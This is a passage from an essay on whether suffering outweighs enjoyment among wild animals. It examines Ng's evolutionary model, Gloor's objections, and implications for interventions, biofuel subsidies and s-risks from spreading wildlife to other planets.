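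The balance between enjoyment and suffering also depends on the assumption that they cost the same. Under that assumption, the square-root curve makes their totals equal whatever the number of failures. If the same cost produced 10% more suffering than enjoyment, total suffering would be 21% greater than total enjoyment, and if it produced 10% less, total suffering would be 19% smaller. Economists have found that people dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, which might suggest that suffering costs less to produce. Groff and Ng reply that losses in the wild more often threaten an animal's survival, so animals could have evolved a stronger aversion to them even at equal costs. This is plausible, but it shows only that the costs could be equal.

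More basically, Tomasik sees no reason why evolution would limit the cost of feelings in losers as well as winners, since only the winners pass on their genes. Groff's explanation in his talk was that selection minimises expected cost. No gene is certain to be in a winner, so a cost to nine animals in ten should count for more than a cost to one in ten.

That explanation works if suffering uses up resources while an animal can still breed. It doesn't work for the pain of dying. A larva being swallowed by a predator will leave no descendants, however much energy it spends on pain. And if the main cost is growing and maintaining the nerves, which Ng includes among his costs, then every animal spends resources on both capacities whether it succeeds or fails. The constraint becomes C_E + C_S, without the n. Enjoyment and suffering are then equally intense, and with n failures per success, total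 suffering is n times total enjoyment. This would support Ng's conclusion, but it relies on an assumption about costs that neither paper makes and nobody has tested.

### What feelings are for

Ng treats feelings as rewards for reproductive success and penalties for reproductive failure. Groff and Ng concede in their correction that feelings may have other functions. If feelings evolved mainly to regulate mood or focus attention, the ratio of failures to successes would matter less, and researchers would need to know how often an animal is in situations where focus helps.

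Reproductive failure is also a poor measure of how well an animal's life goes in some species. Mal Graham, a researcher at Wild Animal Initiative who responded to Groff's talk, pointed out that the vast majority of ants never reproduce. Nearly every worker ant would be a failure under Ng's model, even though a worker that feeds the colony is doing what selection shaped it to do.

Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions whether even people pursue reproductive gains for the sake of pleasures that are good in themselves. If an animal eats only to stop its hunger, success brings relief but nothing positive for E to measure. Widening the gap between success and failure would then mean making the hunger worse. This seems too strong as an account of all animal pleasure, given the evidence of play and song that Browning and Veit collected. Ng's equation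 cannot settle the matter, however, because Ng assumes in it that success is enjoyable.

Graham also questioned whether evolution optimises single traits, since animals inherit their ancestors' designs. No engineer would give an upright animal the human spine, which carries over features from life in the trees. Groff accepted the point and added that economists make the same mistake when they assume people always find the best option.

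### The Evening Out Argument

In a post that accompanied the 2019 paper, Groff drew a simpler lesson from the mathematics: the more probable suffering is, the less severe it should be. Gloor (2026) named this the Evening Out Argument in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*. He compares suffering to an alarm. An animal can bear a loud alarm that rarely goes off, but if the alarm goes off constantly and the animal can do little about the danger, it is a burden with little benefit. Gloor had seen people in effective altruism give this reasoning a fair amount of weight, and he thinks it fails for much of what animals feel.

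Gloor thinks it works best for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and spend that time mating. An adult mayfly gains little from protecting a leg it will need so briefly, so it may not feel much when it loses one. Baby sea turtles also die in large numbers, but a turtle that survives may live for another 50 to 80 years and needs its limbs throughout. Every turtle that breeds survived the dangerous early period, as did its ancestors. Gloor therefore sees no reason why hatchlings should feel less pain when birds catch them. The usefulness of pain to an animal that survives is what matters, and the death rate alone does not show this.

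This is a good objection to inferring mild pain from high mortality, but it is less decisive against the possibility that sensitivity changes with age. Gloor thinks turtles wouldn't evolve to feel pain only after surviving the most dangerous period, but he gives no evidence about hatchlings. His comparison also supports the Evening Out Argument for some very numerous animals, since many adult insects have little time left to use what they learn from an injury. This is less true of their young. Gloor notes that mayfly nymphs live much longer than the adults and have more reason to avoid harm.

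He also distinguishes feelings that teach a lesson from those that act as standing motives. Pain from a burn can teach an animal to stay away from fire. Hunger makes it look for food now, and an animal that got used to hunger would stop looking. Prey that lost their fear because predators were always near would soon be eaten. So we shouldn't expect selection to make hunger and fear fade just because they are frequent. Gloor expects such states to be unpleasant more often than pleasant, because there are many ways for an animal's condition to be wrong and few for it to be right. But this doesn't establish how unpleasant they are. Hunger has to be strong enough to make an animal forage, and a mild but persistent hunger might be enough.

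Some suffering has no use. An animal can't groom away a parasite inside its body, and a parasite often benefits from keeping its host alive, so the pain can continue for a long time. Old animals develop arthritis after they have finished breeding, when selection has little effect on them. In these cases, Gloor argues, preventing the malfunction would reduce an animal's fitness more than tolerating the pain does. He sees no equally common malfunction that leaves animals too happy, since an animal in constant bliss would neglect what it needs to do to survive. Arthritis adds little to total suffering in species where almost no animals reach old age, but parasites can affect animals at any age.

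Gloor applies Graham's example of the spine to feelings, which may likewise be left over from conditions that no longer exist. A single mechanism also need not control all suffering. Separate systems seem to govern fear and the pursuit of rewards, and an animal that evolved to fear less might injure itself more.

*Most animals have bad lives* raises another objection to the Evening Out Argument. If pain is mostly wasted on animals that die young, then so is pleasure, and selection should reduce both. This does not follow in Ng's model, because only successful animals incur the cost of enjoyment, and there are few of them. One commenter on the essay similarly argued that an insect that reaches adulthood has beaten tremendous odds, and its enjoyment probably outweighs the brief suffering of its siblings. But the essay also points out that there is no evidence that animals develop a vastly greater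 capacity for pleasure later in life. In the model, enjoyment can predominate only if there is some such difference. At a = 3/4, with only nine failures per success, the successful animal enjoys 729 times as much as each failing one suffers.

Tomasik commented that he had never considered Ng's mathematical result more than an extremely weak argument, and Groff agreed that such arguments are very speculative and deserve "relatively low epistemic weight". Groff had also written that suffering "may very well dominate" in nature, and that the correction shows only that it does not have to.

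Gloor's objections therefore weaken the case for taking the correction as evidence that nature is happier than it looks, but they do not restore Ng's proof. The curve C^(3/4) satisfies every assumption of the 1995 proposition but not its conclusion, even if a baby turtle feels as much pain as an adult.

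## What the claim changes in effective altruism and s-risk thinking

Some ways of helping wild animals are worthwhile whether or not suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature. Suppose a thousand animals have an average welfare of −2, for a total of −2,000. A treatment that raises each animal's welfare by 1 brings the total to −1,000. If their average had been +2, the same treatment would have raised the total from 2,000 to 3,000, also a gain of 1,000. But adding a hundred animals with the same average welfare would lower the total by 200 in the first case and raise it by 200 in the second.

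For N animals with an average welfare of w, a small change in the total is approximately

ΔW = N × Δw + w × ΔN

Whether w is positive or negative matters only in the second term, so it matters for decisions that change how many animals there are, such as clearing a forest or restoring a wetland.

According to *From soil-welfare research to the New World Screwworm*, a 2026 essay on helping wild invertebrates, about 3.5 quadrillion insects come into contact with insecticides on American farmland each year. Some products cause hours of seizures, and others kill by infection over several days. If farmers will spray anyway, they should choose the least painful of the equally effective products, whatever the insects' lives were like. Whether they should spray less is harder to say, because that would change how many insects live.

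Curing a disease usually changes both the average welfare and the number of animals, because animals that would have died go on to live and breed. The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living mammals and kill nearly every wild animal they infest. Eradicating it would spare those animals up to two weeks of severe pain, but it would also leave more mammals competing for food. If a treatment raised the average welfare in the example by 0.1 and added a hundred animals, total welfare would fall from −2,000 to −2,090 if the animals' lives were bad and rise from 2,000 to 2,310 if they were good.

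In each case, w is the welfare of the animals the decision affects. Even if suffering predominates in nature as a whole, as Ng argues, it may not predominate among the elephants in a particular park.

### What Horta, Ng, Tomasik and Groff recommend

Horta accepts that anyone who takes animals' interests seriously has reason to reduce their suffering even if happiness prevails, but he thinks the balance still matters. People who believe that happiness prevails may be too cautious about intervening, for fear of destroying more happiness than they save. They also have a reason to defend conservation, even when it is worse for the animals that suffer. If suffering prevails, the reasons for this caution and for defending conservation disappear. Horta adds that negative utilitarians, who give priority to reducing suffering, and others who put the worst off first never had these reasons.

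But there is still reason for caution, because an intervention can make a bad situation worse. Horta suggests, for example, feeding starving animals in harsh winters, but the survivors will breed, and on his account most of the offspring of r-selected species have net-negative lives. Feeding them could therefore increase suffering. He doesn't rely much on such measures, which he says would reach few animals. His priorities are public debate, research and opposition to speciesism, the practice of giving less weight to some beings' interests because of their species.

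Ng thinks suffering probably predominates in nature, but he is cautious about intervening. The philosopher Peter Singer had said that interfering with wildlife would be more likely to increase suffering than to reduce it. Ng told Carpendale that he agreed with a qualified version: "For now, wildlife should be largely left alone." He would help farm animals first, because people know more about their suffering, can reduce it cheaply without upsetting ecosystems, and are more willing to accept a duty to do so. He hopes that further research and general advances in science, technology and the world economy will eventually allow people to reduce suffering in the wild.

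Ng also said that even a 5% probability that suffering predominates would be too high to ignore. Such a probability is a good reason for research but a poor one for reducing populations, because we should usually want to keep a group of animals if there were only a 5% chance that they had bad lives.

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik replies to Singer that most past human interventions in nature were never meant to help animals. He suspects that many reduced suffering anyway because they reduced habitat. He compares this with the familiar argument for vegetarianism that it would be better for a broiler hen never to exist than to spend 45 days in cramped conditions before slaughter. He thinks that if this is a good argument for hens, it can also apply to wild animals.

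However, he does not propose a campaign against wilderness, because many people value it and he thinks that opposing them would make enemies and damage the cause. He also thinks that some environmental protection, especially limiting climate change, may help the major powers cooperate in the long run. Like Horta, he puts outreach and research first.

After their 2019 correction, Groff and Ng advised people who care about wild animals to support research and, in the meantime, to hold conventional views on conservation. They argue that if the effect on animals is ambiguous, it makes sense to decide based on nature's better-known benefits and harms to humans. This is sensible for someone who thinks the evidence is evenly balanced. But the correction affects only the model of the resources feelings use, and Horta and Tomasik rely mainly on early deaths. A reader convinced by that argument has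 no reason to treat the effect on animals as zero.

### How Wild Animal Initiative handles the uncertainty

Wild Animal Initiative is a charity that conducts and funds research on wild animal welfare. Its *Core Concepts* (2023) defines a net-negative life as one that an individual would rather not have lived, because its bad experiences outweighed its good ones. An insect presumably has no opinion about its life as a whole, so the definition can be applied to insects only by comparing their bad experiences with their good ones. The charity thinks such lives are especially likely in populations where most of the young die soon after birth. It warns that many efforts to help animals aim to increase their numbers, which would harm a population whose members have net-negative lives on average. It leaves open whether people should reduce such populations, and asks how they could do so humanely.

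For now, Wild Animal Initiative prefers interventions that don't depend on whether suffering predominates in nature. Its *Ensuring positive outcomes when managing wildlife for welfare* (2026) gives the example of replacing lethal pest control with contraceptives that keep the population at the same size. Managers would start with a small trial, monitor other species too, and expand the programme only as their confidence grew. The charity says nobody yet knows enough to choose between whole habitats based on the welfare of the animals in them. It would accept some "safe mistakes", meaning interventions that might turn out badly on average but managers can easily reverse and learn from.

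People change animal populations all the time, so waiting for certainty isn't a neutral option. Cameron Meyer Shorb points out that distributing bednets against malaria and reducing factory farming also affect wild animals indirectly, yet nobody demands certainty about those effects first. This is a fair reply to anyone who holds projects for wild animals to a stricter standard than everything else, but it doesn't make the effects of a particular project easier to predict.

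### The dispute over biofuel subsidies

In March 2026 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published a database of 28 possible ways to help wild animals. Its researchers had about 20 hours for each report, according to Bob Fischer's *A Database of Near-Term Interventions for Wild Animals* (2026). The third entry examines biofuel subsidies as a way to reduce the number of invertebrates.

The idea is that subsidies encourage farmers to turn grassland into cornfields, which contain fewer invertebrates. The entry's figures for animals at least 2 mm long are 970 per square metre of grassland and 357 per square metre of corn, a difference of 613. As *From soil-welfare research to the New World Screwworm* reports, it attributes the conversion of 2.1 million hectares to American biofuel policy. That is 21 billion square metres, so

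613 × 21 billion ≈ 12.9 trillion fewer animals

The essay gives this as a yearly figure. But a density measures how many animals are alive at one time. Many of these animals live for less than a year, so the number of lives prevented each year could be much higher.

The entry estimates that advocates have practically no influence over the subsidy policy, since politicians from corn-growing states defend it and the industry has already built its infrastructure. It does not urge advocates to lobby for subsidies, and Fischer and his co-author say that the list of interventions is not a statement of their organisation's values.

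In the comments, Vasco Grilo, who writes about the effects of charity and farming on soil animals, asked Fischer whether any of the 28 interventions robustly increased total welfare once soil animals were included. Fischer thought that none obviously did. He added that biofuel subsidies would be "quite appealing" to someone sufficiently focused on suffering. Grilo then questioned whether the subsidies reduce invertebrate numbers at all, citing estimates for temperate grasslands, savannas and shrublands:

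| Animals per square metre | Grassland and similar habitats | Cropland |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 mm long (database entry) | 970 | 357 |
| Ants, termites and other larger arthropods (Grilo) | 172–7,000 | 900–6,400 |
| Mites and springtails (Grilo) | 70,000–170,000 | 11,000–37,000 |

Grilo's central estimate was that cropland has about 600 more of the larger arthropods per square metre, although the ranges overlap almost completely. Mites and springtails clearly become scarcer. He found no clear evidence of whether farming increases or reduces the number of nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous soil animals. Fischer replied that he was not confident that the subsidies reduce invertebrate populations. He had assumed that mites and springtails matter most, but accepted that other animals might matter more.

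So even proof that soil animals have bad lives would not settle whether the subsidies help them. If mites and springtails account for most of the suffering, the subsidies probably reduce it, but if nematodes do, nobody knows what effect the subsidies have. The researcher who studied blocked culverts for the same database had a similar problem. Clearing the culverts would let fish move between stretches of river, but the researcher could not tell whether this would help on average, even assuming that fish in connected rivers have good lives.

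Critics objected to the entry's premise, arguing that reducing populations means killing animals or destroying their habitat, and that doing this on a guess about how insects feel is dangerous, particularly since extinction is permanent. The reply was that the opposite guess can also do great harm. If insects have bad lives, people who protect and expand their habitats because they believe those lives are good will cause an enormous amount of suffering.

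Both sides have a point, but wrongly eliminating a species is harder to correct than wrongly preserving one, because nobody can bring back an extinct species, whereas people can still reduce a protected population later. This favours preserving species while the question remains open, although each year of delay means more suffering if the animals' lives are bad. Irreversibility is a weaker objection to ploughing up grassland that farmers could later resow. Fischer and his co-author acknowledge that the database's researchers did not assess the risk of shortening or preventing good lives, which makes any intervention that reduces populations look safer than it may be.

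In *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, Gloor says that disagreements about whether suffering predominates in nature matter little in practice. People who focus on clear, near-term effects might let their view influence small choices, such as whether to replace a lawn with gravel. But he argues that even people convinced that suffering predominates should avoid large interventions, because of irreversible effects, unpredictable consequences, and norms against fanaticism and acting alone.

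The biofuel case partly supports Gloor. Advocates can't change the policy, and nobody knows whether it increases or decreases the total number of soil animals, so knowing the balance of suffering and enjoyment in their lives would make little practical difference today. But the policy already operates on a very large scale, and governments can revise it through ordinary democratic means. An environmental group that campaigned against it would not be acting alone or destroying a rainforest. If the group cared about soil animals, it would want to know whether the trillions of lives it was protecting were good or bad. The question may therefore affect more decisions than Gloor allows, even though other unknowns make it hard to act on an answer.

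The claim can even affect donations to help people. GiveWell recommends charities that save lives cheaply. The 2026 essay cites Grilo's estimate that each dollar given to GiveWell's top charities adds 137 square metres of cropland for a year, because the people they save need food. Few donors would stop funding bednets because of a guess about mites, and Gloor's warning against fanaticism is a good reason to keep funding them.

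### Spreading wild animals beyond Earth

Horta describes suffering as a by-product of reproductive strategies that succeed in passing on genes. If people took wildlife beyond Earth, they could spread this suffering too. This connects Ng's question with s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond what has existed on Earth.

Tomasik describes three ways this could happen. People might terraform Mars, making it more like Earth, and fill it with wildlife. They might send probes to seed other planets with living material, which is called directed panspermia. They might also run simulations of ecosystems so detailed that the simulated animals could feel pain. Only the last possibility depends on a computer program being able to have feelings. Tomasik fears that people would do these things without giving much thought to the animals, and he thinks preventing this is more important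 than any help for wild animals today. He also sees a possible benefit in space travel, because if other planets already have wild animals, probes might one day help them.

An s-risk is defined by the amount of suffering, which can be astronomical even when enjoyment exceeds it. Suppose wildlife on one planet experiences 100 units of suffering and 110 of enjoyment. A thousand such planets would have a surplus of 10,000 units of enjoyment, but also 100,000 units of suffering. Someone who weighs the two equally would call this an improvement, while someone who thinks a unit of suffering matters more than 1.1 times as much as a unit of enjoyment would call it a disaster. A pond in which every animal has a bad life is too small to be an s-risk.

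The 2026 essay on invertebrates gives a reason to care about suffering that does not depend on whether it outweighs enjoyment. In its view, creating a life with frustrated desires is bad, and preventing such a life is not a loss. Anyone who accepts this has a reason not to seed planets with life, even if Ng was wrong that suffering predominates on Earth. For people who weigh suffering and enjoyment equally, the balance between them remains decisive.

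They would also need to know whether life elsewhere would turn out like life on Earth. One commenter on Gloor's post cited a 2021 theoretical argument by O'Brien that evolution indirectly selects for suffering. The commenter thought it might also do so directly, because punishment often motivates animals better than reward. Gloor replied that animals learn to avoid punishment, but keep seeking out rewards and get better at obtaining them. The commenter answered that many painful situations are hard to avoid. Neither argument establishes how much suffering there would be on another planet, though some seems likely, since animals there would also produce more young than could survive.

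Gloor thinks the balance of happiness and suffering in nature matters little for the far future too. He argues that there are better ways to use the resources of space than filling it with Darwinian ecosystems, so spreading these ecosystems would never be a top priority, even for people who believe nature contains more happiness than suffering. He suggests a compromise with those who value untouched nature for its own sake, such as keeping a limited number of reserves.

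This is persuasive if people choose deliberately among all possible uses of space, but Tomasik worries mainly about suffering that people multiply inadvertently while pursuing something else. Settlers who terraformed Mars for their own benefit might bring insects and fish because their farms and lakes needed them. Opponents who weigh suffering and enjoyment equally would have to decide whether the animals' suffering would outweigh their enjoyment, because imagining a better use of Mars would not show that the planet would be better without them.
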